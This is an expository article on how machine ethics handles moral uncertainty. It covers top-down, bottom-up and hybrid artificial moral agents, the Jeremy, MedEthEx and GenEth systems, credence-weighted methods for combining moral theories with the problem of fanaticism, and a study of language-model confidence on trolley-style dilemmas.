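# How machine ethics handles moral uncertainty in artificial moral agents

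## Top-down and bottom-up moral machines, and where uncertainty enters each

Machine ethics tries to give machines explicit ways of telling right from wrong. It concerns how the machine itself should act, whereas most work on the ethics of AI concerns the people who build and use it. The field hopes to build artificial moral agents, systems that take moral considerations into account when choosing what to do. The term does not imply consciousness or free will. *Why Machine Ethics?* (Allen, Wallach and Smit, 2006) leaves those questions open and describes the engineering problem as getting artificial agents "to act as if they were moral agents". Much of the field's vocabulary comes from Allen, Wallach and Smit.

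Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser used the term "artificial moral agent" in the title of their 2000 paper, "Prolegomena to any future artificial moral agent". Wallach (2007), in *Implementing moral decision making faculties in computers and robots*, credits that paper with coining the term, though Poulsen, Byford and colleagues (2019), in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents*, attribute it to Wallach and Allen's *Moral Machines: Teaching Robots Right from Wrong*, published in 2009. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) also trace the distinction between top-down and bottom-up designs to the 2000 paper.

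Allen and his co-authors begin their 2006 article with a runaway train that will kill five workers unless someone steers it onto a track where it will kill one, and they ask what a driverless train should do. The brakes might still hold, or the workers might jump clear. Not knowing what an action will bring about is factual uncertainty. Even if the train's computer had every fact right, people would still disagree about what it should do, and a designer may not know whom to believe. Not knowing which moral view is right is moral uncertainty. Better sensors reduce only factual uncertainty. Wallach notes in *The Challenge of Moral Machines* that most people would switch the train to save five, while only a small percentage would push a large man off a bridge to save five. The number of lives saved and lost is the same in both cases, so more facts about the numbers won't settle what to do.

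### Jeremy: doubt about outcomes, none about the theory

A small program called Jeremy accounts for factual uncertainty but not moral uncertainty. The computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson built it as their first attempt to compute ethics, and *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes how it works. The program is named after Jeremy Bentham and follows a version of his theory, hedonistic act utilitarianism, which holds that the right action is the one likely to produce the greatest net pleasure, counting everyone affected equally.

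For each action and each person it affects, the user picks one of five levels of pleasure, from very pleasurable to very displeasurable, and one of three levels of likelihood. Jeremy converts the pleasure levels to 2, 1, 0, −1 or −2 and the likelihoods to 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. It multiplies the two numbers for each person and sums the products:

net pleasure of an action = Σ (pleasure × likelihood), over all persons affected

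The action with the highest sum is the answer, and in a tie the program presents all the leading actions as equally right.

Take an invented case. Ruth has promised to help a neighbour move house on Saturday, and a friend offers her a concert ticket for the same day. She enters her estimates and gets this:

| Action | Ruth | Friend | Neighbour | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with the move | −1 × 0.5 = −0.5 | −1 × 0.2 = −0.2 | 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 | 0.9 |
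| Go to the concert | 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 | 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 | −2 × 0.5 = −1.0 | 1.4 |

Jeremy recommends the concert. If Ruth decides that the neighbour's distress is very likely rather than somewhat likely, the −1.0 becomes −1.6, the concert drops to 0.8, and the recommendation flips to helping with the move. So doubt about outcomes matters a good deal, even though the program treats it crudely. (There is no setting for certainty, and whatever happens in the remaining fifth of cases counts as zero.)

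But Ruth may also think that a promise binds her even when breaking it would make people happier on balance. She has no way to enter that belief, and the promise affects the sum only through the neighbour's disappointment. She also can't enter how confident she is that pleasure is the right thing to add up, so the program in effect treats utilitarianism as certain.

The Andersons concluded that a machine of this kind could follow utilitarianism at least as well as a person with the same data, because it does the arithmetic strictly, stays impartial and can consider every available action. They gave the theory up because it can permit killing one person to save five, which most ethicists reject. They replaced it with a set of prima facie duties, each of which holds unless a stronger duty overrides it, and looked for a way to learn how the duties rank from cases on which ethicists agree. They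 could also have kept utilitarianism as one theory among several, with a degree of belief below 1, as credence-weighted methods do.

### Top-down designs

Jeremy is a top-down design because its makers chose a moral theory first and then programmed it. They could equally have chosen Kant's categorical imperative, the Ten Commandments or Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. A top-down system takes a description of the situation and the available actions, applies the theory, and outputs a ranking or a verdict. In *Morality and Artificial Intelligence*, an interview about the book, Allen counts it as a strength that the system's ethical commitments are explicit in its rules, which can also be used to explain a decision afterwards.

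Allen and Wallach's main objection is computational. To work out which action does the most good, a machine would need extensive knowledge of the world, human psychology and the effects of actions, with no obvious point at which to stop gathering it. Allen calls this a "computational black hole". Jeremy avoids it only because a person supplies every estimate. Allen and Wallach's 2009 book, *Moral Machines*, concludes that top-down theorising is "computationally unworkable for real-time decisions" (quoted in the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review). It is also hard to write rules specific enough to apply unambiguously in all circumstances.

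Moral disagreement enters earlier, when someone chooses which theory to implement. In a 2007 paper, Wallach asks "whose or what morality" that should be, and doubts that any choice would make the system's behaviour acceptable to everyone. He allows that one framework can dominate within a domain, such as four prima facie duties in medical ethics or utilitarianism in finance. A machine that works across several domains would have to balance frameworks, and he adds only that this would be considerably more complex. If the chosen theory has a single principle, the program will not reflect the disagreement. A list of rules can reintroduce some of it, because the rules can conflict. Asimov wrote many stories about problems arising from his three laws, including that of a robot that receives contradictory orders from different people.

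The book's reviewer thinks it gives up on top-down design too early. Luís Pereira and Ari Saptawijaya had used logic programming to implement the principle of double effect, which roughly allows harm as a foreseen side effect of doing good but forbids it as a means. They chose the principle because it fits judgments about trolley cases that are widely shared across diverse populations, and their program gives reasons that people can follow. This is a fair reply to the worry about computation, at least for a narrow class of cases. It is a weaker reply to the worry about moral disagreement, because the method starts from judgments people already agree on and gives no guidance where they disagree.

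### Bottom-up designs

A bottom-up system develops dispositions to act in certain ways by adjusting to examples, rewards or simulated experience, without anyone stating its principles in advance. Wallach's examples include evolutionary algorithms, in which the agents that best meet some criterion survive and reproduce, and schemes of moral education based on theories of child development. In an early experiment, Marcello Guarini trained a neural network to classify short descriptions such as "Jack kills Jill; many innocents are saved" as acceptable or unacceptable, with mixed results. Wallach thought such a network would probably also need top-down principles, both for accuracy and to provide any rationale for its verdicts.

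Allen argues that learning can generalise to new situations from limited information, but that people often cannot tell why a particular outcome occurred in a complex system. Wallach describes an agent that explores courses of action and receives rewards for praiseworthy behaviour, but admits that it is unclear what the goal of an evolving moral agent should be.

Moral disagreement enters a bottom-up system when someone decides which behaviour is praiseworthy, or whose verdicts go into the training set. If two annotators give opposite labels to the same case because one is a utilitarian and the other is not, an ordinary learning algorithm handles the conflict much as it would if one of them had made a slip. It may settle on the majority label or on something in between. Either way, the finished system holds no record that the conflict was about morality. A top-down designer at least has to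 name the theory chosen, whereas in a bottom-up system the choice can go unnoticed.

The bottom-up approach has nevertheless become the common one. In a talk published by the Carnegie Council, Wallach recalls hearing the computer scientist Stuart Russell propose "value alignment", the idea that machines could learn human values by observing human behaviour. He recalls telling Russell that this sounded like a bottom-up approach to machine ethics. In a 2025 doctoral thesis, Stenseke still argues that developers should build moral machines from the bottom up.

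### Hybrid designs and the missing rule for conflicts

Wallach and Allen thought neither approach was sufficient alone, so they proposed combining them, using Aristotle's account of virtue as their model. According to the abstract of their book's chapter *Merging Top-Down and Bottom-Up* (2009), one can describe a virtue such as honesty explicitly, but acquiring it seems to be a bottom-up process of training.

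Allen's interview gives the fullest sketch of how the top-down and bottom-up parts would work together. A trained, reactive layer produces fast responses. Fixed rules would work badly in this layer because a rule like "never borrow a tool without asking" is usually right but occasionally wrong, and recognizing the exceptions requires sensitivity to context. After the action, a second process compares the outcome with top-down principles. If it finds that someone's welfare suffered or that the action violated a right, the agent should retrain its reactions or reform its principles. Allen concedes that this is a very hard problem and may be the point where the project becomes science fiction.

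Moral uncertainty enters that proposal at the word "or". When a trained response and a stated principle disagree, one of them is presumably mistaken, and the design does not determine which. Allen contrasts it with Ronald Arkin's architecture for military robots, which also updates itself after a violation but treats its rules, such as the Geneva Conventions, as known and fixed, so they always take precedence. Allen wants the principles to be open to revision too, which seems more faithful to how people reason about ethics but leaves the machine without a way to decide which side to revise.

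None of these texts supplies a formula for resolving conflicts between moral principles. Allen, Wallach and Smit acknowledge in 2006 that "considerable disagreement exists about moral matters", and that philosophers' principles often suggest incompatible courses of action or fail to recommend any. They describe the engineer's task as finding the right constraints and "the right formulas for resolving conflicts". Wallach's 2007 paper lists conflicts between rules among the challenges for designers but offers no solution. Allen comes closest to taking a position. He thinks any moral principle could give way in a specific situation, and that where no higher principle can settle the matter, duties, consequences and dispositions all matter "but none is paramount". This may well be right as a description of moral life, but a program still has to output one action, so its code will contain some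 ordering or weighting whether or not anyone thought about it. *Artificial Morality* (2005), an earlier paper on strategy by Allen, Smit and Wallach, likewise aims to compare approaches and their criteria for success rather than to decide between theories.

An agent could hand hard cases to a person. The 2006 article asks whether an agent should defer to human controllers if every option might cause harm, and whether it would then be autonomous enough. The Notre Dame reviewer complains that the book raises the same question but doesn't pursue it. The Andersons adopt the idea because even experts disagree about some dilemmas. They argue for starting with programs that advise people and can leave difficult decisions to the user. In their contribution to the 2019 paper by Poulsen and colleagues, they again recommend keeping humans in the loop where "the ethics is not agreed upon". This is workable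 for a hospital adviser but not for the driverless train, which has to decide in a split second.

### Measuring uncertainty in language models

Large language models learn their moral dispositions largely from text and human feedback, so they fall mostly on the bottom-up side. In *Dropouts in Confidence*, Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how uncertain such models are about moral dilemmas. They used the format of the Moral Machine, an MIT online experiment (separate from Wallach and Allen's book) that asked people whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. They tested 32 open models from six families, including Llama, Qwen and Gemma. One set of dilemmas had 9,000 scenarios, a thousand for each of nine dimensions such as more lives against fewer, young against old, or humans against pets. Another had 10,000 scenarios that mixed the dimensions at random.

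For the first set they started the model's answer with the word "Case" and read off the probabilities it gave to "1" and "2" as the next token. If p is one of these probabilities, the uncertainty is the binary entropy

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which is 1 bit at fifty-fifty, about 0.47 at ninety-ten and 0 when the model is certain.

Confidence differed more between models than between dilemmas. Most Gemma models answered firmly on every dimension, while the Llama models tended to be hesitant throughout. People strongly prefer saving more lives but are almost evenly split on whether the car should swerve or stay its course. Most of the models were about equally confident on both questions, so their hesitation did not match where people are divided.

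Kwon and colleagues next added noise by randomly switching off 5% or 10% of the models' attention weights while they answered, a technique called dropout. They estimated how much each of the nine features shifts the chance of sparing someone, for humans and for each model, and measured the distance between the two sets of numbers. At 10% dropout, 24 of the 32 models moved closer to human preferences, seven moved away and one did not change. Qwen3-1.7B improved most, with its distance falling from 1.808 to 1.300. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 was the closest match overall, going from 0.686 to 0.522, while the smallest Llama got worse, going from 1.170 to 1.291.

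The team's explanation is that dropout reduced overconfidence, but their own breakdown of the entropy makes this doubtful. They separate the total entropy of the answers pooled over all scenarios from the conditional entropy, which is the average uncertainty within a single scenario. The difference, mutual information, measures how much the answer depends on the scenario. A model that gives "1" a probability of 0.95 in half the scenarios and 0.05 in the other half has a total entropy of 1 bit, but a conditional entropy of only about 0.29 bits. Dropout raised the total entropy and the mutual information and left the conditional entropy almost unchanged. On average, then, the models were about as confident in each answer as before, but their answers split more evenly between "1" and "2" and varied more with the scenario. That change could bring a model closer to human preferences without making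 it less confident on average.

This measure also differs from moral uncertainty as defined above. An even split between two tokens could come from a conflict between moral views, but it could also come from a confusing prompt or from noise, which the experimenters added themselves here. And an agent unsure whether utilitarianism or a duty-based view is correct would still answer with full confidence whenever both recommend the same action. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that dropout made alignment worse on some dimensions, including age and species. They also acknowledge that models should ideally learn their uncertainty from training data that reflect cultural norms, instead of having it injected when they answer.

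## Learning a principle from cases on which ethicists agree

After Jeremy, the Andersons rejected all theories with a single absolute principle, including Kant's, because such theories miss how obligations conflict. They turned to the philosopher W. D. Ross, who in 1930 listed seven prima facie duties: fidelity (keeping promises), reparation (making up for wrongs), gratitude (returning favours), justice (treating people as they deserve), beneficence (doing good), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and self-improvement. Because Ross separates doing good from avoiding harm and makes the second duty stronger, his theory can explain why it is wrong to kill one person to save five.

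When duties conflict, Ross's only advice is to use intuition. *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, by Anderson and Anderson, illustrates the problem with an example. You have promised to clean your elderly parents' gutters today, but a friend whose car has broken down phones to ask for a lift and reminds you that you owe her a favour. Fidelity is a reason to help your parents, gratitude is a reason to help your friend, and beneficence is a reason to help either. The Andersons object that relying on intuition lets people rationalise whatever suits them and gives a machine no guidance.

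To fill the gap, they borrowed John Rawls's idea of reflective equilibrium, which means going back and forth between particular cases and general principles. They would collect cases on which ethicists agree, have a program find a principle that fits them, test the principle on further cases, and revise it where it fails.

### MedEthEx

Anderson and colleagues first tried this in MedEthEx, a program that advises health workers on one type of dilemma. When a competent adult patient has refused a recommended treatment, the health worker must decide whether to try again to change the patient's mind or accept the decision as final. The team used three duties from Beauchamp and Childress's *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, a standard text in medical ethics: nonmaleficence, beneficence and respect for autonomy.

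Each action gets a score on each duty. For nonmaleficence, −2 means the action will probably allow severe harm and +2 that it will probably prevent it. Beneficence is scored the same way for the patient's quality of life. Autonomy takes only three values: −1 for trying again, +1 for accepting a decision the worker believes is not fully autonomous, and +2 for accepting one that is. A decision is fully autonomous if the patient understands the situation and is free of outside pressure and internal constraints such as pain or irrational fear. The harm and the benefit at stake can each be absent, moderate or severe, and the decision is either fully autonomous or not, which makes 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 possible cases.

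The right answers came from a book by Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and from the project's own ethicist. The team trained the program on four cases:

1. A patient refuses, on long-held religious grounds, an antibiotic that would almost certainly save his life.
2. A patient refuses a drug that would only ease some symptoms of a passing virus, because he has heard false rumours that it is unsafe.
3. A patient with incurable cancer refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, because he has convinced himself that he doesn't have cancer.
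4. A patient refuses safe surgery to remove a large growth from his face. The doctor thinks he is depressed and that the operation could transform his life.

The table gives the scores in the order nonmaleficence, beneficence, autonomy. The last column shows the right action's scores minus the wrong action's.

| Case | Try again | Accept | Right action | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 2, −1 | −2, −2, 2 | Accept | −4, −4, 3 |
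| 2 | 0, 1, −1 | 0, −1, 1 | Accept | 0, −2, 2 |
| 3 | 1, 1, −1 | −1, −1, 1 | Try again | 2, 2, −2 |
| 4 | 0, 2, −1 | 0, −2, 1 | Try again | 0, 4, −2 |

MedEthEx learns from these by inductive logic programming, a form of machine learning that looks for logical rules covering every positive example of a relation and no negative ones. The relation here is "supersedes": one action supersedes another if it is ethically preferable. The four cases are the positive examples, and swapping the two actions in each gives four negative ones. The program found four clauses, and an action supersedes the other if its differences meet all three lower bounds in any one of them:

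| Clause | Nonmaleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | −4 | 3 |
| 2 | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| 3 | 1 | −4 | −2 |
| 4 | −4 | 3 | −2 |

A difference can't fall below −4, so a bound of −4 excludes no cases, and Clause 1 depends on autonomy alone. For this dilemma, the team puts the clauses into words as the principle that a refusal should be challenged if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would involve any violation of nonmaleficence or a severe violation of beneficence.

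The 2009 article by the Andersons describes a case outside the training set. A patient refuses an antibiotic on religious grounds, but this time the likely complications are mild. Accepting the refusal scores −1, −1, 2 and trying again scores 1, 1, −1, so the differences in favour of accepting are −2, −2, 3. Clause 1 applies, and accepting supersedes trying again. In the other direction the differences are 2, 2, −3, and no clause allows −3 on autonomy, so the program recommends accepting. If the patient had refused because of a false rumour instead, accepting would score only 1 on autonomy. The differences would then match those of the cancer case, and the program would recommend trying again under clause 3.

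Anderson and colleagues say that giving each duty a fixed weight could not capture these judgments, and the training cases alone show why. Let n, b and a be positive weights for nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy. Case 1 requires 3a > 4(n + b), and case 3 requires n + b > a. Together they imply 3a > 4a, which is impossible. The contradiction arises because the experts accept a fully autonomous refusal however much harm is at stake, but override a doubtful one to prevent even moderate harm.

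The principle learned from four examples gives the right answer in all 14 remaining cases. This is a neat result, though the training and test answers came from the same book and the same ethicist. It shows that the judgments follow a simple pattern the program can recover, but it is weaker evidence that other ethicists share them.

### Outside the 18 cases

The clauses give contradictory results for some other combinations of scores. The following example is a hand calculation from the published clauses and does not appear in the 2006 paper. Suppose action A is one point worse than action B on every duty. A's differences are −1, −1 and −1, which satisfy clause 2, so A supersedes B. B's differences are 1, 1 and 1, which also satisfy clause 2, so B supersedes A.

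Each duty's difference can run from −4 to 4, so there are 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 combinations. In 151 of them, each action supersedes the other, including the harmless one where the two actions have identical scores. None of the 18 cases is among these 151. This happens because the program restricts a clause only as far as it must to exclude the negative examples it was given. In the 18 cases, the two actions always differ by 2 or 3 points on autonomy, so no example tests what clause 2 permits when the difference is small.

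Anderson and colleagues admit that the space a clause covers can be "somewhat speculative", and they expect to correct it as new cases come in. That is reasonable while an expert supervises. But their decision procedure outputs an action once it finds that the action supersedes the alternatives, and they describe no warning for the user when an alternative also supersedes that action. One of their reasons for choosing this kind of rule is that its consistency can be checked automatically, and such a check would have found the conflict.

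The same calculation shows that the clauses select at least one action for every combination, so the learned principle cannot represent doubt.

### What happens to disputed cases

The design handles moral uncertainty before learning begins by excluding disputed cases from the training set, because the program can learn a principle only to the extent that experts agree on the answers. The Andersons want advisers to leave disputed decisions to the user, but the learned clauses always produce an answer, so someone has to use other means to recognise that a decision is disputed.

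In their 2009 article, the Andersons respond to the worry that ethicists may not agree at all. They argue that most ethicists reject the view that dilemmas have no single correct answers, and that people who defend it dwell on unresolved issues such as abortion while overlooking the consensus on slavery. They also hope that spelling out the features of a dilemma will settle some disputes, or at least show exactly what the parties disagree about. Finally, they say that machines should probably not act where ethicists have reached no consensus, "even if it means that we cannot use them as some would like".

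Anderson and Anderson (2014), in *GenEth*, drop the earlier "probably" and maintain that machines should not make decisions where ethicists genuinely disagree. They expect this to be a minor restriction, because people are more likely to agree on how machines should treat us than on how we should treat one another. The policy matters more once the machine acts for itself, as it does in *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot*. There, Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018) ran the approach on both a simulated and a real robot.

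### GenEth and its test

GenEth is a more general tool for extracting principles from ethicists' judgments. MedEthEx started with a fixed list of duties, whereas GenEth builds its list as an ethicist enters cases. It begins with a principle under which every action is preferable to every other, then raises the principle's lower bounds until no negative case satisfies them. If this excludes a positive case, GenEth adds another clause.

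When two cases have identical scores but opposite verdicts, GenEth detects a contradiction. The ethicist must then find a morally relevant feature that distinguishes the cases, or use a finer scale. This works well if somebody has overlooked a distinction. It can't help two ethicists who agree on every feature but weigh them differently. The Andersons recognise this kind of disagreement and say that GenEth can reveal it for discussion, but the machine must not decide such cases until the ethicists resolve it.

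The Andersons' main example is a car that must decide whether to take control from its driver. GenEth used six cases to learn a principle with five clauses. Under one clause, an action is preferable if it does better at staying in lane, and under another, if it does better at preventing imminent harm to people. If a person is standing in the road and the car could take over and swerve into a clear lane, taking control is preferable because it prevents harm, but leaving the driver in control is also preferable because the car stays in its lane. The published clauses therefore contradict each other on a case that hardly anyone would find difficult. (The Andersons don't discuss this case, which is another check on their clauses.) They do say that the principle comes from few cases and doesn't cover everything an assisted-driving system might do, and an ethicist could enter this case and repair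 it.

To evaluate GenEth, the Andersons devised an "Ethical Turing Test", which compares a program's choices with those of ethicists. They asked five ethicists 28 multiple-choice questions about medication reminders, refusals of treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Of the ethicists' 140 answers, 123 (88%) matched the system's.

The test inflates that figure in two ways. About 60% of the questions came from the cases on which GenEth had trained, and one of the five ethicists was the project's own, who agreed with the system on all 28 questions. The other four agreed on 95 of 112 answers, or about 85%, with individual rates from 75% to 89%.

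All five ethicists agreed with the system on 17 of the 28 questions, and a majority agreed with it on the other 11. The Andersons treat this as a consensus on all 28. But if one dissenting expert counts as genuine disagreement, their own policy would bar a machine from deciding those 11. The ethicists disagreed most about refusal of treatment, the dilemma the Andersons had chosen for MedEthEx partly because medical ethicists tend to agree. The Andersons reply that this domain is ethically sensitive and that autonomous systems are less likely to operate in it.

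### Two critiques

Lucas and Comstock (2015), in *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?*, object to the starting point. They discuss EthEl, the Andersons' system that reminds an elderly patient to take medication and decides when to report a refusal, using the principle learned for MedEthEx. The Andersons prefer Ross's theory partly because it allows for "needed exceptions" to simpler theories. Lucas and Comstock reply that this begs the question, because a moral theory should determine whether the exceptions people ordinarily make are justified.

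They propose a utilitarian agent, HedonMed, which would look for actions that are good enough for everyone's happiness rather than the best one. When it lacked time or information, it would use rules of thumb resembling Ross's duties. It would give much the same answers as EthEl at first but might later diverge, for instance by overriding a fully autonomous patient's decision in the rare cases where welfare required it.

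The charge has some force, since agreement with ethicists' intuitions counts in Ross's favour only if those intuitions are evidence. But Lucas and Comstock begin by assuming that consequences determine what is right and that happiness is the only good, which the Andersons could equally call begging the question. They also concede that both programs must start from expert intuitions and that, for now, a machine should act consistently with Ross's duties. HedonMed would even withhold a verdict so unpopular that people would switch the program off. Lucas and Comstock also misdescribe the Andersons' method. They say EthEl adds up the scores on the three duties, but in the first MedEthEx training case addition favours trying again, by 3 to −2, and the experts chose to accept the patient's decision.

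Hooker and Kim raise a different doubt in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, a 2018 conference paper. They argue that moral intuitions shift with irrelevant circumstances and that professional ethicists' intuitions are no more reliable than other people's. Their evidence about ethicists is indirect because, as they note, the review they cite examines whether ethicists behave consistently with their beliefs and doesn't test their intuitions.

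Hooker and Kim's own method requires that an agent be able to believe rationally that its reasons for acting would still hold if everyone with the same reasons acted the same way. Stealing a watch because you can get away with it fails this test, since shops would lock up their watches if everyone did that. An action must also not interfere with other people's coherent plans unless they have given informed consent. For a patient who declines a drug of small benefit, the method gives a different answer from the experts on whom the Andersons relied. Hooker and Kim argue that telling a supervisor does not violate the patient's autonomy, because the patient merely prefers that the supervisor not know, and a preference is not a plan of action. If the patient would lose some privileges as a result, the machine may tell the supervisor only with prior informed consent.

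They also think the Andersons' scores can't protect autonomy. Suppose a company could benefit ten thousand shareholders by giving false testimony that sends an innocent manager to prison. They say the violation of the manager's autonomy would have to count as −10,001 to prevent this, but −2 would be enough if there were only one shareholder. This objection assumes that the scores are added up. A learned clause can make autonomy decisive whatever the other scores are, as clause 1 does, provided that ethicists have supplied a case from which it can be learned.

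Their objection about disputed cases is harder to answer. A machine may have to act, and doing nothing is also a choice. *Towards Moral Machines* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), an interview with the couple, contains the nearest thing to a reply. Asked whether a machine might go back and forth endlessly between two duties, Michael Anderson says that if they are so closely tied, it could choose either when time runs out. That is fine for a near tie but less convincing when four ethicists favour one action and a fifth strongly objects, because the choice would not use information the machine could have about how opinion is divided. The 2014 paper on GenEth briefly suggests using that information by attaching a probability to each clause according to the size of the majority behind its training cases.

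## Weighing several moral theories by credence

The Andersons would stop a machine from deciding cases on which ethicists disagree. In 2017 Kyle Bogosian proposed letting the machine decide such cases, but building it to be uncertain about morality, with its confidence divided among several theories. *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (2023) summarises two of his reasons. Engineers, policymakers and philosophers find it hard to cooperate on a machine while they disagree about the morality it should follow. And if opinion is widely split, any single theory a designer picks is unlikely to be right.

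The statistical reason for weighing several theories is weaker than it looks. Someone who picks one of ten equally plausible theories has at least a 90% chance of picking a wrong one, but rival theories agree about most everyday actions, so the chance of a wrong action is much lower. The argument matters most where the theories disagree. People who can't agree on a theory may find it easier to cooperate by giving each theory a share of influence, though they then have to agree on the shares.

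### Maximising expected choiceworthiness

Bogosian took the framework from the philosopher William MacAskill. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) introduce it with the example of Alice, who could spend £20 on a restaurant meal or on four bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. Alice knows these facts, but she doesn't know how much she owes to distant strangers.

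Two quantities describe her position. Her credence in a theory t, written C(t), is her degree of belief in it, from 0 to 1, and her credences sum to 1. The choiceworthiness of an action a, written W_t(a), is how strongly theory t favours it. Maximising expected choiceworthiness (MEC) means choosing the action with the highest value of

W(a) = Σ C(t) × W_t(a), over all theories t.

The arithmetic is much like Jeremy's, with theories in place of people and credences in place of likelihoods. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Alice has a credence of 0.3 in a demanding theory that scores the nets 10 and the meal 0, and 0.7 in a relaxed theory that scores the nets 0 and the meal 1. Weighted by credence, the nets score 3 and the meal scores 0.7. She should therefore buy the nets even though she thinks the demanding theory is probably false, because much more is at stake if it is true.

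MacAskill and colleagues use "credence" to mean a decision-maker's degree of belief. Weighting theories by credence guards against the decision-maker's own mistakes. Machine ethicists often weight theories by the share of people who support them instead, which is closer to a political compromise. Latent class choice models estimate these shares from people's choices. A theory's share of support can differ from a designer's credence in it, since a designer may know that most people are utilitarians and still doubt utilitarianism.

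### When theories lack a common scale

MEC needs theories that score actions, with meaningful gaps between the scores. *Making decisions under moral uncertainty*, an online introduction, gives the counterexample of a Kantian theory on which lying is worse than not lying, but not by any particular amount. MEC also needs a common unit for scores from different theories. If Alice multiplied all the relaxed theory's scores by 100, its ranking of actions and the ratios between its scores would stay the same, but the meal would now score higher, by 70 to 3.

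MacAskill and colleagues therefore treat MEC as the default and depart from it when the theories provide less information. If the theories score actions but share no unit, each theory's scores can be rescaled to have the same variance, a rule known as variance voting. For theories that only rank actions, MacAskill adapts a voting method that *Normative uncertainty and social choice* (Tarsney, 2019) describes as a kind of weighted Borda count. In a Borda count, an action gets a point from a theory for each alternative the theory ranks below it. The weighted version multiplies each theory's points by the credence in that theory and adds the results across theories.

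A hypothetical care robot notices that a patient has skipped a dose. It has a credence of 0.6 in a theory that puts the patient's welfare first and 0.4 in one that puts privacy first.

| Action | Points from welfare theory | Points from privacy theory | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the doctor | 2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Say nothing | 1 | 2 | 1.4 |
| Delete the record | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |

The robot chooses to say nothing. If it could not delete the record, telling the doctor would win by 0.6 to 0.4, so the option of deleting it reverses the result even though neither theory ranks that option first.

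Tarsney objects that the Borda count implicitly turns rankings into scores. In the example, the privacy theory doesn't specify how much worse it is to tell the doctor than to say nothing, yet the count doubles that gap because another action ranks between them. Still, a machine using this method can give some weight to a theory that only ranks actions, which it can't do with MEC.

### The firefighting robot

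A common scale creates problems of its own. In *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023) describe a firefighting robot in a smoke-filled hallway that has time to attend to only one room. The room on the right contains a collapsed person who will die without help. The room on the left, whose door is closed, has four registered residents, and the robot estimates a 50% chance that they are at home.

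The utilitarian scores match the expected deaths: −1 for going left, which abandons one person, and −2 for going right. The deontological theory imposes a near-absolute duty to save someone in immediate danger. It scores going left at −10,000, and going right at −1,000 because the residents might be there. The robot has a credence of 0.99 in utilitarianism and 0.01 in deontology, for instance because nearly everyone with a stake in its behaviour is a utilitarian. MEC gives:

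- Left room: 0.99 × (−1) + 0.01 × (−10,000) = −100.99
- Right room: 0.99 × (−2) + 0.01 × (−1,000) = −11.98

The robot goes right, so deontology determines its choice with only 1% of the credence, which is called fanaticism. With these scores, deontology would determine the choice at any credence above 1 in 9,001.

Whether this is a mistake depends partly on what the credences represent. People buy fire insurance even though a fire is unlikely, because the stakes are high, and someone unsure about morality might reasonably treat an unlikely duty the same way. But Szabo and colleagues mainly treat credence as public support. MEC then lets 1% of the public overrule the other 99% if the minority's theory uses large enough numbers.

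Variance voting would avoid the result here. With only two actions, rescaling turns each theory's scores into +1 and −1, so the left room wins by 0.98 to −0.98. Szabo and colleagues don't accept that differences in order of magnitude can simply be normalised away, because high stakes can be part of a theory. Their example is the prohibition on torture in international law, which applies whatever the consequences.

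The trimmed mean and the weighted median keep the common scale but are less sensitive to extreme values than the average. For each action, the trimmed mean removes the theories that give the lowest scores, up to a total credence of k, and those that give the highest, up to the same limit, then averages the rest. With k = 0.1, deontology drops out for both rooms, leaving −1 for the left room and −2 for the right, so the robot goes left. The weighted median is the score with at most half the credence above it and at most half below. It gives the same result for each room, so the robot again goes left.

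Szabo and colleagues prove that these results generalise. Under MEC, for any set of theories and actions, someone could determine the ranking by adding new theories with an arbitrarily small total credence. The trimmed mean prevents this only if the added theories have a total credence of at most k. The median prevents it for any total below 0.5.

The median's drawback is that it can ignore stakes. Once one theory has more than half the credence, the others have no effect, however large the differences between their scores. If the split were 0.51 to 0.49, the robot would still go left, although almost half its credence would lie with a theory that scores the left room 9,000 points lower than the right. At exactly 0.5 each, the median averages the two scores, giving −5,000.5 for the left room and −501 for the right, and the robot switches rooms. The trimmed mean can change just as abruptly.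 With k = 0.1, deontology has no influence at a credence of 0.10 but fully determines the choice at 0.11. Szabo and colleagues suggest a moderate amount of trimming as a compromise and leave the details to future work, but a different k would only change the credence at which this jump occurs.

### Letting credences depend on the situation

*Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2026) argues that fixed credences are a mistake. In its example, a robot is in a burning hospital in a country under blockade. One room holds an unconscious patient, and another holds insulin that could save many diabetics if the blockade continues. The robot has little time or computing power and wrongly predicts that the blockade will last, when a more thorough analysis would have shown that it will probably end soon.

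One proposal is to lower the credence in utilitarianism for the left room only, using a small factor such as 0.1, because the robot can't reliably predict what saving the insulin there will achieve. The credence for the right room stays the same because the consequences of saving the one patient there are easy to foresee.

This breaks the weak Pareto principle, which requires the combined ranking to favour one action over another whenever every theory does. Suppose utilitarianism and deontology each have a credence of 0.5. Utilitarianism scores the left room 10 and the right room 9, while deontology scores them 2 and 1, so MEC favours the left room by 6 to 5. If the context changes the credences for the left room to 0.1 for utilitarianism and 0.9 for deontology, its total falls to 2.8 and MEC favours the right room, although both theories still favour the left. Szabo and Modgil regard such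 reversals as a version of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group can disappear when the groups are combined. They don't think the reversals are necessarily undesirable.

A simpler approach is to treat doubt about how long the blockade will last as factual uncertainty, which belongs in the utilitarian score as a lower expected number of lives saved. Adjusting the credence instead lowers confidence in a moral theory because of a poor forecast. That may be a useful shortcut for a robot that can't estimate the probabilities, but it is a questionable reason to reject an action that both theories favour.

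### Agents that learn and plan under moral uncertainty

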